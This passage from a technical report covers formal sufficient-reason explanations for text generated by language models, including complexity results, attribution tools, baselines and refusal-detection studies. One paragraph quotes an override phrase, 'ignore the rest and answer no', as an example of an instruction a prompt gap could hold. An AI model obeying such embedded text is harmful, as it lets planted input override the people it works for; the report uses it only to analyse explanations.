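A set of inputs can be a sufficient reason for a token when the earlier output is held fixed but not when the generator runs again, and the reverse can also happen. The set {b} above is sufficient for the second token only while the first stays fixed. For the opposite case, a generator might copy a bit a and then write "yes" if the copy matches a. Every run ends in "yes", so the empty set is a sufficient reason when the generator runs again. With the first token fixed at 1, changing a to 0 creates a mismatch that never occurs in a real run, so the minimum reason is {a}.

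### Explaining the exact text

The exact text is the right target when the wording itself has consequences, for example when a computer will execute the output as a command. Checking a fill-in takes at most T steps, and the check can stop at the first token that differs. With a transformer, the check takes a single pass over the altered prompt followed by the original text. If the original token is still the most probable at every position, greedy decoding would produce the same text again.

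The drawback is that the explanation tends to include most of the prompt. If changing one prompt token by itself can alter even one word of the output, that token is in every sufficient reason for the exact text. A long reply has many words that each prompt token could alter. Suppose a customer asks a support model for a refund and signs with her name, and the reply greets her by name before refusing. Her name is then in every sufficient reason for the reply, although it probably did not affect the refusal.

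### Explaining a property

The customer would do better with a function g that returns only "refund granted" or "refund refused". For models that reason in writing before they answer, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) splits the output into a reasoning trace R and a final answer A. Setting g(R, A) = A removes the trace from the target, so fill-ins that reword the reasoning but lead to the same answer no longer count as changes.

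This approach requires g to be supplied as a working procedure. Checking a reason then means running the generator on every fill-in and applying g to each result. If g takes polynomial time and the horizon is in unary, one can attach a circuit for g to the end of the unrolled run, so checking stays in coNP and the minimum problem stays in Σ₂ᵖ. For some properties, such as whether a generated program ever halts, no algorithm can evaluate g on every text.

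People recognise refusals easily but have trouble writing a procedure to detect them. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 bare refusals by GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." A search for that sentence would catch most of them, but it would do worse on newer models, which vary their wording and tend to give a reason.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tested whether the log-probability that a small Llama model's reply begins with "I can't" could substitute for judging from the full reply whether the model refused. About 88% of refusals began this way. On a balanced sample, the log-probability ranked a refused prompt above an answered one in about 76% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. To get the true labels, a language model and human reviewers rated full replies to 11,000 prompts, using a rubric with four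 kinds of refusal and five kinds of compliance.

When g is a trained judge of this sort, even a proven sufficient reason guarantees only the judge's verdict, which may be wrong. For example, if a fill-in produces an oddly worded refusal and the judge misclassifies it, the refusal may count as a change.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, chose a property that a program can test. Their prompts contain worked examples of how to translate a request into logical expressions, and the property is that the model still produces the same expressions as before for two sets of test requests when the examples are shortened. They shorten the examples by *delta debugging*, a software-testing method that keeps removing chunks of an input as long as the behaviour of interest persists. Each removal that passes is tested a second time, and if the two results differ, the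 verdict is "unresolved". Across six models and two sampling temperatures, they removed an average of 65.3% of the examples' characters, with individual results from 38.4% to 87.3%.

Delta debugging aims for a *1-minimal* result, where removing any single remaining piece loses the behaviour. This is weaker than strict minimality, because removing several pieces at once might still preserve the behaviour. Alfageeh and colleagues also tested only deletions, so they did not prove that the remaining text is a sufficient reason.

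### Explaining the distribution

If a model samples its output, an explanation of one text may only explain a chance result. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) used prompts for which different reasoning traces led to different outcomes. It cut the model's reasoning after each sentence, generated ten new completions from each cut, and scored them for refusal. Even the whole of such a prompt does not force a refusal, so no subset of its tokens does. One can still ask which parts of the prompt determine how likely a refusal is.

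A random version of the three-bit generator shows how demanding this target can be. Whenever the old rule gives "yes", the new generator writes "yes" with probability 0.9 if c is 1 and 0.8 if c is 0. Whenever the old rule gives "no", it writes "no" with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding still produces the same texts, but changing c alone now lowers the probability of "1 yes" from 0.9 to 0.8, so the only sufficient reason for the distribution is {a, b, c}. If the user tolerates changes of up to 0.15, {a, b} is enough again.

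This is the target for questions about how often something happens, such as a failure rate over many conversations. It also takes the most computation to check. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* proves that even the total probability of all texts of a given length is #P-hard to compute.

### How the targets are ordered

A set that is sufficient for the exact text is sufficient for every property of that text. The proof is this report's own. If F(x_S ; z) = F(x) for every fill-in z, then g(F(x_S ; z)) = g(F(x)) for any property g. Every minimum reason for the text is therefore a sufficient reason for the property, so a minimum reason for the property never has more parts than one for the text.

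The order reverses for contrastive sets. Any change that flips the property also changes the text, so the smallest change that flips the property is at least as large as the smallest one that changes the text.

The result about sizes holds for minimum reasons but not for minimal ones. Suppose a generator copies x1 and then writes the value of x1 OR (x2 AND … AND xn), with all inputs at 1. The exact text has only one minimal reason, {x1}. For the final token alone, greedy deletion can return the other n − 1 parts, as it did for this function earlier. One way to avoid this is to find a reason for the exact text, then continue deleting parts from it while checking only that the property still holds. The reason this produces is always a subset of the reason for the text.

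The distribution over complete texts is the most demanding target to explain. If two prompts give the same distribution, they also give the same next-token probabilities along the greedy path, so greedy decoding produces the same text as long as ties are broken the same way. A sufficient reason for the distribution is therefore also sufficient for the greedy text and all its properties. The distributions must be exactly equal for this to hold, because even a small difference can change which token is most probable.

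A reason for the exact text is also sufficient for each token when the earlier output is held fixed, since every prompt consistent with the reason produces that output followed by the token. Whether reasons for single tokens can be combined into a reason for the text is a separate problem.

### What current attribution tools measure

Most explanation tools for language models return scores instead of sufficient reasons. They change parts of the prompt, or compute gradients, and score each part by its effect on some number. That number is the tool's real target, and it is often the log-probability of a response that the model has already given:

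log p(y | x) = log p(y1 | x) + log p(y2 | x, y1) + … + log p(yT | x, y1, …, yT−1).

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses exactly this sum. Two general software libraries, Inseq (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023, *Inseq*) and Captum (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*), offer the sum or its individual terms. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores the sentences of a source document. The MExGen framework (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*) also works for models that return only text, and *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) likewise needs only the text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents a method called CAGE.

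| Tool | Response during the test | Number that the scores explain |
|---|---|---|
| Inseq, by Sarti and colleagues | Original, fixed | Probability of one output token at a time, or another quantity the user selects |
| Captum, by Miglani and colleagues | Original or user's own text, fixed | Sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, by default |
| ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues | Original, fixed | Probability of the response, rescaled to log(p / (1 − p)) |
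| MExGen, by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, with access to probabilities | Original, fixed | Average log-probability per token |
| MExGen with text only | Generated anew | Similarity to the original response, on one of several measures |
| TokenSHAP, by Horovicz and Goldshmidt | Generated anew | Overlap in words with the original response, with rarer words counting more |
| CAGE, by Walker and Ewetz | Original, fixed | Influence on chosen output tokens, including influence through earlier output |

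Nguyen groups Captum with Inseq as a tool that explains single tokens and treats the generated text as input. But in Miglani and colleagues' own account of Captum, the features are parts of the prompt, and the default target is the whole generated text. Captum can also show scores for single tokens, so a user has to check which mode produced a given result.

ContextCite can also explain a single statement within a response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then hold fixed everything the model wrote before that statement, so their scores leave out any influence the source had through the earlier text.

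Adding up scores over a text can hide large effects, because positive and negative scores cancel. Miglani and colleagues gave a model a prompt about Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida, and scored how each detail affected three interests in the continuation. "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. The 1.08 is the largest effect they list, but the three scores add up to about −0.07, so an explanation of the three interests together would give the city almost no weight.

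Walker and Ewetz raise another objection to the sum: it counts only the prompt's direct influence on each output token. In the three-bit generator, a affects the "yes" only through the first token. If a method splits the credit for "yes" equally between the first token and b, discarding the first token's share leaves b as the only prompt part with credit. CAGE passes that share back to a, so a and b each get half. On tasks with several reasoning steps, Walker and Ewetz report average gains of up to 40% in how faithfully the scores reflect the model's behaviour.

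A log-probability differs from all four targets because it can change a lot while the output stays the same. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a log-probability of about −1. If a change to the prompt lowers each token's probability to 0.6, the log-probability falls to about −51, but greedy decoding still produces the same text. But if a single token's probability drops from 0.51 to 0.49 and its only alternative rises to 0.51, the log-probability changes by just 0.04 and the text is different.

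If the original response still has a probability above one half, greedy decoding reproduces it, because each of its tokens must also have a conditional probability above one half.

When a model samples its output, a tool that explains one fixed response explains a single draw from the distribution. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) makes the choice of response less arbitrary by generating 500 responses and explaining the most frequent one.

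Formal methods have so far focused on models that read text and return a label. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) computes sets of words that, if kept, provably preserve such a model's prediction when the other words are replaced. It limits the allowed replacements because otherwise the explanation may be the entire input. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* trains classifiers of film reviews and sentence pairs to output each label with a small set of words sufficient to produce it, and tests those sets by masking the other words.

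In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a language model produces the explanation. It queries an exact checker to find minimal sufficient reasons for the decisions of a hidden Boolean rule, not for its own text. There appears to be no published method that proves sufficient reasons for text that a language model generates over many steps.

### Signs of a mismatch between target and question

When an explanation is meant to answer a question about the prompt, a large share of weight on the model's own words is a warning sign. Nguyen measured this share on 120 short factual questions with OLMoE-1B-7B, an openly available language model. When every token in the context could receive weight, the generated text received 29% of the total, the user's question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting tokens the rest.

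When Nguyen fixed the generated text and scored only the prompt, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed. Its rank correlation with the old ranking was 0.63, where 1 means the same order, and nearly half of the top five tokens were different. Switching only from a token's raw score to its log-probability gave a correlation of 0.57. So when two tools disagree about which words matter, they may be explaining different targets, which is worth checking before concluding that one of them is wrong.

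Similarity scores can miss a change in a text's answer or suggest a change when the answer is the same. "The transfer is approved" and "The transfer is not approved" share almost all their words, so a tool based on word overlap may register little change even though the decision is reversed. Two refusals worded differently may get a low similarity score even though the decision is the same.

The usual quality tests do not detect this problem. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), existing metrics assess whether scores reflect each part's contribution to the original response. Nguyen also recommends matching the test to the target. The test should measure the same number that the scores explain, and for a span of text it should rescore the original span instead of generating a new one. This tests the method well, but it assumes that the target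 was the right thing to explain.

To test whether an explanation addresses the user's question, one can change the parts of the input it marks as important, run the generator again, and check whether the behavior the user asked about changes. In the refund example, a tool that explains the log-probability of the reply may give the customer's name a high score, because deleting the name makes the original greeting far less probable. If the model still refuses the refund under any other name, the tool has explained the greeting rather than the refusal.

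## Choosing what replaces the parts left out of an explanation

Testing a sufficient reason requires deciding how to treat the tokens or features it leaves out. The definition used so far lets them take any possible value. Many tools for language models use less computation by deleting the other tokens or overwriting them with a fixed placeholder, called a *baseline*. A third option is to allow only values that could plausibly occur, such as prompts a person might write or states a robot can reach.

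The choice affects which sets count as reasons and how hard they are to find. These are the classes for neural networks, including text generators with greedy decoding and a horizon written in unary:

| Treatment of the other parts | Checking a set | Minimum reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | P (one run) | NP-complete |
| Set them to a baseline | P (one run) | NP-complete |
| Allow every value | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
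| Allow every plausible value, as judged by another network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The results in the first two rows depend on the horizon being written in unary. If the horizon is in binary and the window is fixed, even a baseline check is PSPACE-hard. This follows from the switch generator in the PSPACE-hardness proof. When the switch is 0 and the baseline is 1, the empty set passes the check exactly when the simulated machine does not accept.

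### A prompt of two bits

An invented generator writes "even" if its prompt contains an even number of 1s, and "odd" otherwise. On the prompt 1, 1 it writes "even". Whether a set of bits is a sufficient reason for that output depends on the treatment:

| Treatment | Keep nothing | Keep the first bit | Keep both bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the rest | Yes | No | Yes |
| Baseline 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
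| Baseline 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every value | No | No | Yes |
| Only prompts whose two bits match | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The output depends on both bits, but only the "every value" row requires both. Under deletion or baseline 0, removing both 1s leaves the count even, so the empty set passes. Baseline 1 equals the prompt, so replacing bits changes nothing and every set passes.

When the bits left out are deleted or replaced with 0, adding a bit to a sufficient set can make it insufficient, so sufficiency is not monotone. Greedy deletion can then return the whole of a two-bit prompt, because removing either bit alone leaves an insufficient set, even though the empty set is sufficient.

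If a set is sufficient for every value of the omitted parts, it is also sufficient for any baseline and for any restricted range of fill-ins. The smallest set that is sufficient for every value is therefore at least as large as the smallest set for a baseline or a restricted range. Deletion doesn't fit this ordering because it changes the length of the prompt. For example, if a generator outputs the number of tokens in its prompt, no fill-in changes the output, but deleting a token does.

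### Why the search stays hard when the check is easy

Under deletion or a baseline, a set S is its own certificate, because one run of the model shows whether it works. The minimum problem is therefore in NP. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that it is also NP-hard under a baseline, by a reduction from satisfiability:

1. Take a formula φ with n variables. If setting all of them to 1 satisfies φ, the answer is already known.
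2. Otherwise, build a network that computes φ OR (x1 AND … AND xn). Explain its output on the all-ones input, with the all-zeros input as the baseline.
3. Keeping a set S now means setting the variables in S to 1 and all others to 0, so every assignment corresponds to exactly one set.
4. The network outputs 1 on the full input because of the AND. A smaller set can preserve that output only by satisfying φ. A reason with at most n − 1 parts therefore exists exactly when φ is satisfiable.

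The same proof works for deletion if the prompt has one distinct token per variable and the network treats a variable as true when its token is present.

It also shows that even minimal reasons are NP-hard to find under a baseline, although checking a candidate reason takes a single run. The full input is a minimal reason exactly when φ has no satisfying assignment, so an algorithm that always returned a minimal reason would decide satisfiability. This argument is the report's own.

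Bassan, Eliav and Gur also state that it is NP-hard to approximate the minimum baseline reason within a factor of n^(1 − ε), for every ε > 0. Their proof has a gap. It turns the problem of finding a largest clique in a graph (a set of nodes that are all connected to each other) into that of finding the smallest set of nodes outside a clique. The largest clique is hard to approximate, but the nodes outside a clique form a vertex cover of the missing edges, and a simple algorithm finds a vertex cover at most twice the minimum size. The claim is still true, and the satisfiability proof can be adapted to show it. The adapted proof starts with m variables and adds inputs that appear only in the AND, until there are n inputs in total. If φ is satisfiable, at most m parts are enough, and otherwise all n are necessary. With enough added inputs, the ratio n/m exceeds n^(1 − ε).

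### How much the baseline matters

A baseline is meant to represent missing information, but a network processes it like any other input. If the baseline for a robot's speed sensor is zero, for example, the network receives the same reading as when the robot is standing still. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image classifier that correctly detects a brain tumour in a scan but switches to "healthy" when irrelevant regions are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible. Systematic shifts of this kind are called *missingness bias*. Researchers measure it by comparing how often a model predicts each class on masked and on intact inputs.

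*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* shows that whether a set of pixels is sufficient for a prediction can depend heavily on what replaces the other pixels. The paper reports tests on images of handwritten digits, using sets chosen by Anchors, an established method that looks for small sufficient sets by sampling. The sets preserved the prediction for 97.5% of images when an attack could alter the other pixels only slightly, for 91.1% when the other pixels were random, and for 16.1% when they were all zero. The last figure is surprising because zero is a natural baseline for these images, whose borders are already blank.

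In a test on film reviews, the sets of words chosen by Anchors preserved the classifier's prediction in 89.1% of cases when random words replaced the rest of the review, but in only 39.6% when the classifier's mask token did. Sets chosen by another method, SIS, did better with the mask token (97.9%) than with random words (89.0%). A reported success rate for a sufficient set therefore means little unless the replacement is also reported.

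### Greedy rationales for text

Vafa and colleagues give the most detailed study of deletion for text generation. They look for the smallest set of context tokens that still yields the same next token. Their greedy search can be fast, because attention takes time quadratic in the number of tokens and most candidate sets are tiny. Finding a reason of m tokens in a context of t tokens takes time of order m³t. For ten tokens out of 1,000, that is within a constant factor of the time for one run on the full context. On their test sentences, the greedy search took 0.30 seconds on average, while trying all subsets in order of size took over a minute.

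Deleting tokens is a problem for GPT-2 because it learned from unbroken text. The remaining tokens keep their original positions, so deletion leaves gaps that never occurred in training. For example, if the only visible token is "the" and it is not in first position, GPT-2 predicts another "the".

Vafa and colleagues would ideally average the model's predictions over everything that could fill the gaps. With three tokens and the second one missing, this is

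p(y3 | y1) = Σ_k p(y3 | y1, y2 = k) · p(y2 = k | y1).

Averaging a model's predictions over every way to fill in 20 missing tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would require a sum of about 10⁹⁴ terms. Researchers instead tuned GPT-2 on texts with randomly deleted words until its predictions on incomplete contexts approximated this average. Half of the training contexts were complete. For the rest, they drew a length at random and then a random subset of tokens of that length. Choosing uniformly among all subsets would have produced almost no short contexts, since 99% of the subsets of 1,024 tokens contain between 464 and 560 tokens. The tuning took 15 hours on one graphics processor and did not reduce the model's accuracy on complete text.

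The tests of the tuned model used sentences with a known long-range dependency. In one, a traveller lands in Japan, a sentence in brackets mentions an unrelated dream, and the text ends just before the name of the capital. The other methods in the comparison ranked tokens by gradients or attention weights and added them in that order until the model predicted the right word.

| Measure | Greedy search | Other methods |
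|---|---|---|
| Average tokens in the reason | 7.1 | 14.5 to 38.0 |
| Size relative to the true minimum | 1.2 times | 2.6 to 7.4 times |
| Reasons with no token from the irrelevant sentence | 43% | 0% to 13% |

A ratio of 1.2 is far better than any fast method can guarantee in the worst case, according to theory. But Vafa and colleagues could compute the true minimum for only 40 examples, and it was six tokens or fewer in each, so longer reasons may be further from optimal. More than half of the greedy reasons also contained words from the irrelevant sentence.

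They also compared the reasons with human judgements on 107 story passages. One person ranked the words of a passage by how informative they were, and another saw the words one at a time until they guessed the final word. People needed 6.0 words on average, and the greedy search needed 17.9 tokens. The two overlapped modestly, with an F1 score of 0.35 (1 would be a perfect match), but more than for any other method.

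Without the tuning, the greedy reasons for the long-range sentences were nearly twice as long, at 13.1 tokens. The shorter reasons explain the tuned model rather than the original GPT-2, and equal accuracy on complete text does not show that both models rely on the same words. In one of Vafa and colleagues' experiments, two small transformers, one trained with word deletion and one without, did equally well on complete strings of bits but behaved differently on incomplete ones.

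### Later approaches to incomplete inputs

Bassan, Eliav and Gur object that deleting words at random during training doesn't settle which words to remove or how many, and may remove words the model needs. They instead train the model itself to choose which words to remove.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its output. Their correction replaces z, the model's vector of class scores on a masked input, with Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the corrected scores favour the class predicted for the intact input. This fitting problem is convex, so standard training converges to the best W and b. One model they tested, Llama-3.1-8B, received medical questions with up to nine tenths of the words replaced by a placeholder. They report that the correction consistently reduces the bias and often matches or beats more computationally demanding remedies.

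The correction is much larger for text generation, where every token in the vocabulary is a class. With 50,000 tokens, W has 2.5 billion entries, although a version that only rescales each score needs 50,000. The correction can also make the test circular. It learns to restore the original answer even when the masked input no longer contains the evidence for it, so a set may pass the test because of the correction.

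One can also avoid gaps by keeping only the end of a text. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) defines the *minimal context length* as the smallest number of final tokens from which a model still predicts the correct next token, with a probability more than 0.2 above the runner-up's. A context of n tokens has only n such endings, so n runs are enough to find the exact minimum. The drawback is that keeping a distant word means keeping everything after it. In the earlier example, an ending that includes "Japan" must also include the whole irrelevant sentence.

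### Allowing every value

Letting the omitted parts take every possible value removes the dependence on a baseline, but a single run can no longer confirm that a set of parts is a sufficient reason for the output. The Σ₂ᵖ-hardness proof by Barceló and colleagues, which *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* extends, starts from a formula and a list of variable settings that make it true. The problem is to decide whether at most k of those settings are enough. A reason could also fix variables that are not on the list, so the proof makes k + 1 copies of the formula, each with its own version of the unlisted variables, and requires all copies to be true. A reason with k parts cannot fix an unlisted variable in every copy, so in at least one copy the listed settings it fixes must make the formula true on their own.

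That argument covers Boolean inputs. For real-valued inputs, Bassan, Eliav and Gur add a small circuit that computes

| |x − 1/2| − 1/2 |

for each input x. The result is zero only if x is 0 or 1. If any input has another value, the network returns the original label, so only Boolean fill-ins can change the output and the old proof still applies.

Real values also complicate the upper bound, because a counterexample might need numbers too long to write down. The certificate instead lists which ReLU units are active. Once these are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether a suitable input exists.

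For language models, the main problem with this treatment is that ten free tokens can be filled in about 10⁴⁷ ways, and nearly all of them are nonsense. Some meaningful fill-ins also cause problems, since a gap of a dozen tokens has room for "ignore the rest and answer no". If a model follows such instructions wherever they appear, a sufficient reason must leave no gap long enough to hold one. The resulting explanation is correct, but the user learns little from it about the original prompt.

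### Allowing only plausible values

Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, exclude nonsense with a second model c that outputs 1 for plausible inputs and 0 for others. A set S is then a sufficient reason if

f(x_S ; z) = f(x) for every fill-in z with c(x_S ; z) = 1.

This condition is monotone, since keeping more parts can only reduce the number of fill-ins to consider. Greedy deletion therefore still finds a minimal reason with n checks.

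Excluding implausible fill-ins can make explanations smaller, but not easier to find. Amir and colleagues consider simple classifiers paired with a neural network that tests whether fill-ins are plausible. One of these classifiers is a decision diagram, which is like a decision tree whose branches can rejoin.

| Problem | Decision diagram | Decision diagram with neural test | Linear model | Linear model with neural test |
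|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting fill-ins | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The proof puts all the difficulty in the test c. For any network h and input x, the classifier f outputs 1 on x and 0 everywhere else, which even a linear model can do. The test c accepts exactly the inputs on which h gives a different answer from h(x). A plausible fill-in then changes f's output exactly when it changes h's, so explaining the trivial classifier f is as hard as explaining h.

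An odd feature of this construction is that c rejects x, the very input to be explained. With a neural test, this is easy to repair by making c accept x as well, because x itself can never be a counterexample. (The repair is this report's own.)

If f is a neural network, adding the test c does not raise the problem's complexity class, because one larger network can compute "c rejects the input, or f gives the original answer". Two linear models cannot be combined into one linear model this way. For a linear classifier with a linear test, the smallest-change problem rises from P to NP-complete. It becomes harder because the classifier can require a weighted sum to be at least some total and the test can require it to be at most that total, so the change must make the sum equal that total.

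The guarantee covers only prompts that the test c accepts, so the explanation may fail on a real prompt that c wrongly rejects. If c accepts nonsense, the explanation may become larger than necessary.

Even a perfect test can produce misleading reasons. Suppose the plausible prompts are the messages in a company's archive, each with a unique order number. Keeping the order number leaves only one plausible prompt, the original, so the number is a sufficient reason for anything the model writes, even if it has no effect on the output.

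The relaxed definition mentioned earlier samples the fill-ins from a distribution and requires the output to stay the same with probability at least δ. Bassan and colleagues trace the first complexity result for this version to Wäldchen and colleagues in 2021. The minimum problem is hard for NP^PP, the class of problems that an NP algorithm can solve if it can also check in one step whether most cases pass a test. This version loses monotonicity, because holding another input can lower the probability that the output stays the same. For the rule "x2 is 1 or x1 is 0" at the input (1, 1), with random bits as fill-ins, that probability is 3/4 if nothing is held but only 1/2 if x1 is held.

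Replacing the distribution with a finite list of real inputs makes a minimal reason easier to find only if the guarantee is strict, meaning it must hold for every listed input that matches the parts kept in the explanation. One can then check a set of parts by running the model on all the matching inputs, and greedy deletion finds a minimal reason in polynomial time. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding even a minimal reason for one prediction is NP-hard if the guarantee only has to hold with probability δ.

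### States that a policy can reach

For a policy, whether a replacement is plausible depends partly on the environment. For example, a hypothetical robot in a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 9 moves one cell to the right from cells 0 to 4 and otherwise stays put. It starts in cell 2, moves to cell 3 and moves right again. The explanation should cover both moves, and the input parts are the robot's positions before each move.

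If the two positions can vary independently, both are needed to explain the two moves, because fixing only the first would allow the robot to jump to cell 7, where it would not move. The transition rule excludes that jump, since a robot that moves right from cell 2 must arrive in cell 3. Under this rule, the first position alone is a sufficient reason for both moves.

So is the second position alone, because the robot can only have reached cell 3 from cell 2. But the second position only lets an observer infer where the robot was, and did not cause the first move. A user who wants causes should therefore restrict the reason to the starting state or observations made before the action.

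The transition rule has the opposite effect on contrastive sets. When the positions are independent, changing the second position alone alters the second move, but under the rule both positions have to change together to alter it.

In Amir and colleagues' terms, c now accepts a sequence of states if each one follows from the previous state and action. Applying their framework to policies is this report's own step. If a polynomial-time program can check each transition and the horizon is written in unary, checking a reason stays in coNP and the minimum problem stays in Σ₂ᵖ.

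Checking a reason for a single action can be harder if the fill-ins must be states that the policy can reach from its starting point. With n-bit states, deciding whether a state is reachable is PSPACE-complete. Suppose the policy takes the same action in every state but one. The empty set is then a sufficient reason for that action exactly when the one exception is unreachable, so checking a reason becomes PSPACE-hard. One can avoid this difficulty by replacing reachability with a simpler condition that all reachable states satisfy, such as a speed limit. The guarantee remains valid, but the reason may be larger because some unreachable states still count as fill-ins.

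## When explanations of single steps explain the whole output

Unrolling turns a run of T tokens into one large network, and a verifier must then analyze all T steps at once. Checking one token at a time is easier because each check involves a single use of the generator. The explanations of single tokens together explain the whole output when the target is the exact text under greedy decoding, but they may not when the target is a property of the text. When the target is the distribution over texts, they give a guarantee that weakens with every token.

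### The exact text splits into single tokens

As before, y1, …, yT is the text that greedy decoding produces from the prompt x, π is the next-token function and S is a set of prompt tokens. S is a sufficient reason for the exact text if and only if

π(x_S ; z, y1, …, yt−1) = yt for every fill-in z and every t from 1 to T.

The proof is the report's own. Suppose the condition holds, and take any fill-in z. By the condition for t = 1, the generator's first token is y1. The generator then reads the altered prompt followed by y1, which is the context in the condition for t = 2, so it writes y2. Repeating this step up to t = T gives the original text. The converse holds because, as noted above, a reason for the exact text is also a reason for each token with the earlier output held fixed.

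The last token yT should be the end-of-text marker, since otherwise S only guarantees how the text begins.

The argument applies to each fill-in separately, so it holds whether the allowed fill-ins cover every value, only plausible prompts, or a single baseline. It also covers sampling with a fixed random seed, because it requires only that the prompt and earlier tokens determine the next token. It does not cover beam search, which keeps several partial texts and can later drop the leading one.

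In the earlier example of a network with 1,000 ReLU units that writes 100 tokens, a verifier now has to solve 100 single-step problems instead of one problem with up to 2^100,000 cases. The complexity class stays the same because even one of these checks is coNP-complete. If the horizon is written in binary, there can also be exponentially many checks.

For transformers, the saving is smaller than this count suggests. In a typical language model, each token's internal vectors depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the model computes them once and reuses them at every later step. With 200 prompt tokens and 50 output tokens, the unrolled run needs vectors at 249 positions, and so does the check of the last token alone. Checking steps separately helps mainly because the output tokens become constants. In the unrolled run, the model chooses each output token by comparing scores across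 the whole vocabulary, and that choice affects everything after it. A verifier can even combine all 50 checks into one query about a single pass, testing whether any fill-in gives a different token the highest score at any of the 50 positions.

### Combining the reasons for single tokens

If S1, …, ST are sufficient reasons for the individual tokens, their union is sufficient for the whole text. Sufficiency is monotone, meaning that adding elements to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so the union is sufficient for every token.

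The union of the tokens' reasons may be larger than necessary. Suppose a generator writes 50 bits from a prompt of 51 bits, all equal to 1, and its token number t is x1 OR x(t+1). Each token has two minimum reasons, {x1} and {x(t+1)}. Choosing {x2} for the first token and {x1} for the rest gives {x1, x2}, which is not minimal because x1 alone forces the whole text. Choosing {x(t+1)} every time gives a set of 50 bits that is minimal but 50 times the minimum size. For a text of T tokens, a union of minimum reasons is at most T times the minimum size, because any reason for the text is also a reason for each token, so no token's minimum reason is larger than the text's.

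Greedy deletion avoids the redundancy if it tests each removal against all T output tokens. It returns a minimal reason for the whole text in one pass, because passing all T checks is still a monotone condition. For 200 prompt tokens and 50 output tokens, this takes at most 200 × 50 = 10,000 queries to a verifier. It usually takes fewer, because the test of a removal can stop at the first output token that changes. Finding a minimal reason for each output token separately also takes up to 10,000 queries, and the union of those reasons would then need another pass to remove redundant prompt tokens, so this is worth doing only if the user also wants the separate reasons.

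Contrastive sets combine without any loss. A set of prompt tokens can change the text exactly when it can change at least one token with the earlier output held fixed, so the smallest change to the text is simply the smallest one found for any token. The hitting-set method for finding a minimum reason then needs only single-token checks:

1. Keep a list of the contrastive sets found so far, and compute a smallest set S that shares an element with each of them.
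2. Check S against all T tokens. If it passes, return it.
3. If a token can change, shrink the prompt tokens outside S to a minimal contrastive set for that token, add it to the list and repeat.

The returned set is a minimum, because no smaller set hits every set on the list. In the worst case, the list grows exponentially long.

The union argument fails for baselines and deletion, where sufficiency is not monotone. For example, a generator might read two bits, write "even" or "odd" for the number of 1s, and then copy the first bit. On the prompt 1, 1 with baseline 0, the empty set is sufficient for "even" and {x1} is sufficient for the copy. Their union is {x1}, which gives the prompt 1, 0, so the generator writes "odd" instead of "even". The rationales that Vafa and colleagues compute for single tokens rely on deletion, so merging them does not guarantee a sufficient set for a longer passage,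 and one would have to test the merged set.

### When the same context gives different tokens

The decomposition assumes that π is a function, so the same context always gives the same next token. Standard software for running language models does not quite meet this assumption. The order in which the hardware adds numbers affects how the results are rounded, and that order depends on what other requests the hardware is handling and how it divides up the text.

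In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) cut model-generated solutions to school mathematics problems at points where the model had nearly chosen another token. He then compared continuing from the model's saved internal state with feeding the same text in again as a new prompt. In the main test, with a 7-billion-parameter model, greedy continuations from the re-fed text diverged from the originals within 32 tokens at 22.8% of these points, compared with 7.9% when the run was repeated from the saved state. With software that fixes the order of the additions, the results were identical at all 395 points tested.

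Because Matteson selected close decisions, the rates for ordinary tokens are probably lower, but a set of prompt tokens can pass all T checks and still fail to reproduce the text on a busy server. To avoid this, one can keep the order of the additions constant, as he recommends, or require the log-probability of each yt to exceed that of every alternative by more than the rounding noise. Re-feeding shifted the next token's log-probability by more than 0.048 at a tenth of his points, so the margin can't be negligible.

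### Why properties do not split

The decomposition fails for a property of the text. The three-bit generator copies a as its first token, which then determines whether b or c decides between "yes" and "no". With the first token held fixed, {b} is sufficient for the second token, but it is not sufficient for "the text ends in yes". The proof fails at the first step because only the property has to be preserved, so the first token may change. The check of the second token then applies to a context that no longer occurs.

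The union of the reasons for all the tokens is still sufficient for any property of the text, since it fixes the whole text, but it can be far larger than the property requires. If a generator repeats a 200-token prompt word for word and then writes "done", the union must include all 200 prompt tokens, even though none of them is needed to explain the ending.

Inductive invariants, adapted here from program verification, offer a compromise between fixing the text and unrolling the run. One lists the acceptable partial texts for each step, then checks that, under every fill-in, each leads to another acceptable one, and that every acceptable complete text has the property. For {b, c} in the three-bit generator, both 0 and 1 are acceptable first tokens. After a 1, b forces "yes", and after a 0, c does, so two checks of the second step prove that {b, c} is sufficient. Fixing the text is the special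 case with one acceptable partial text per step.

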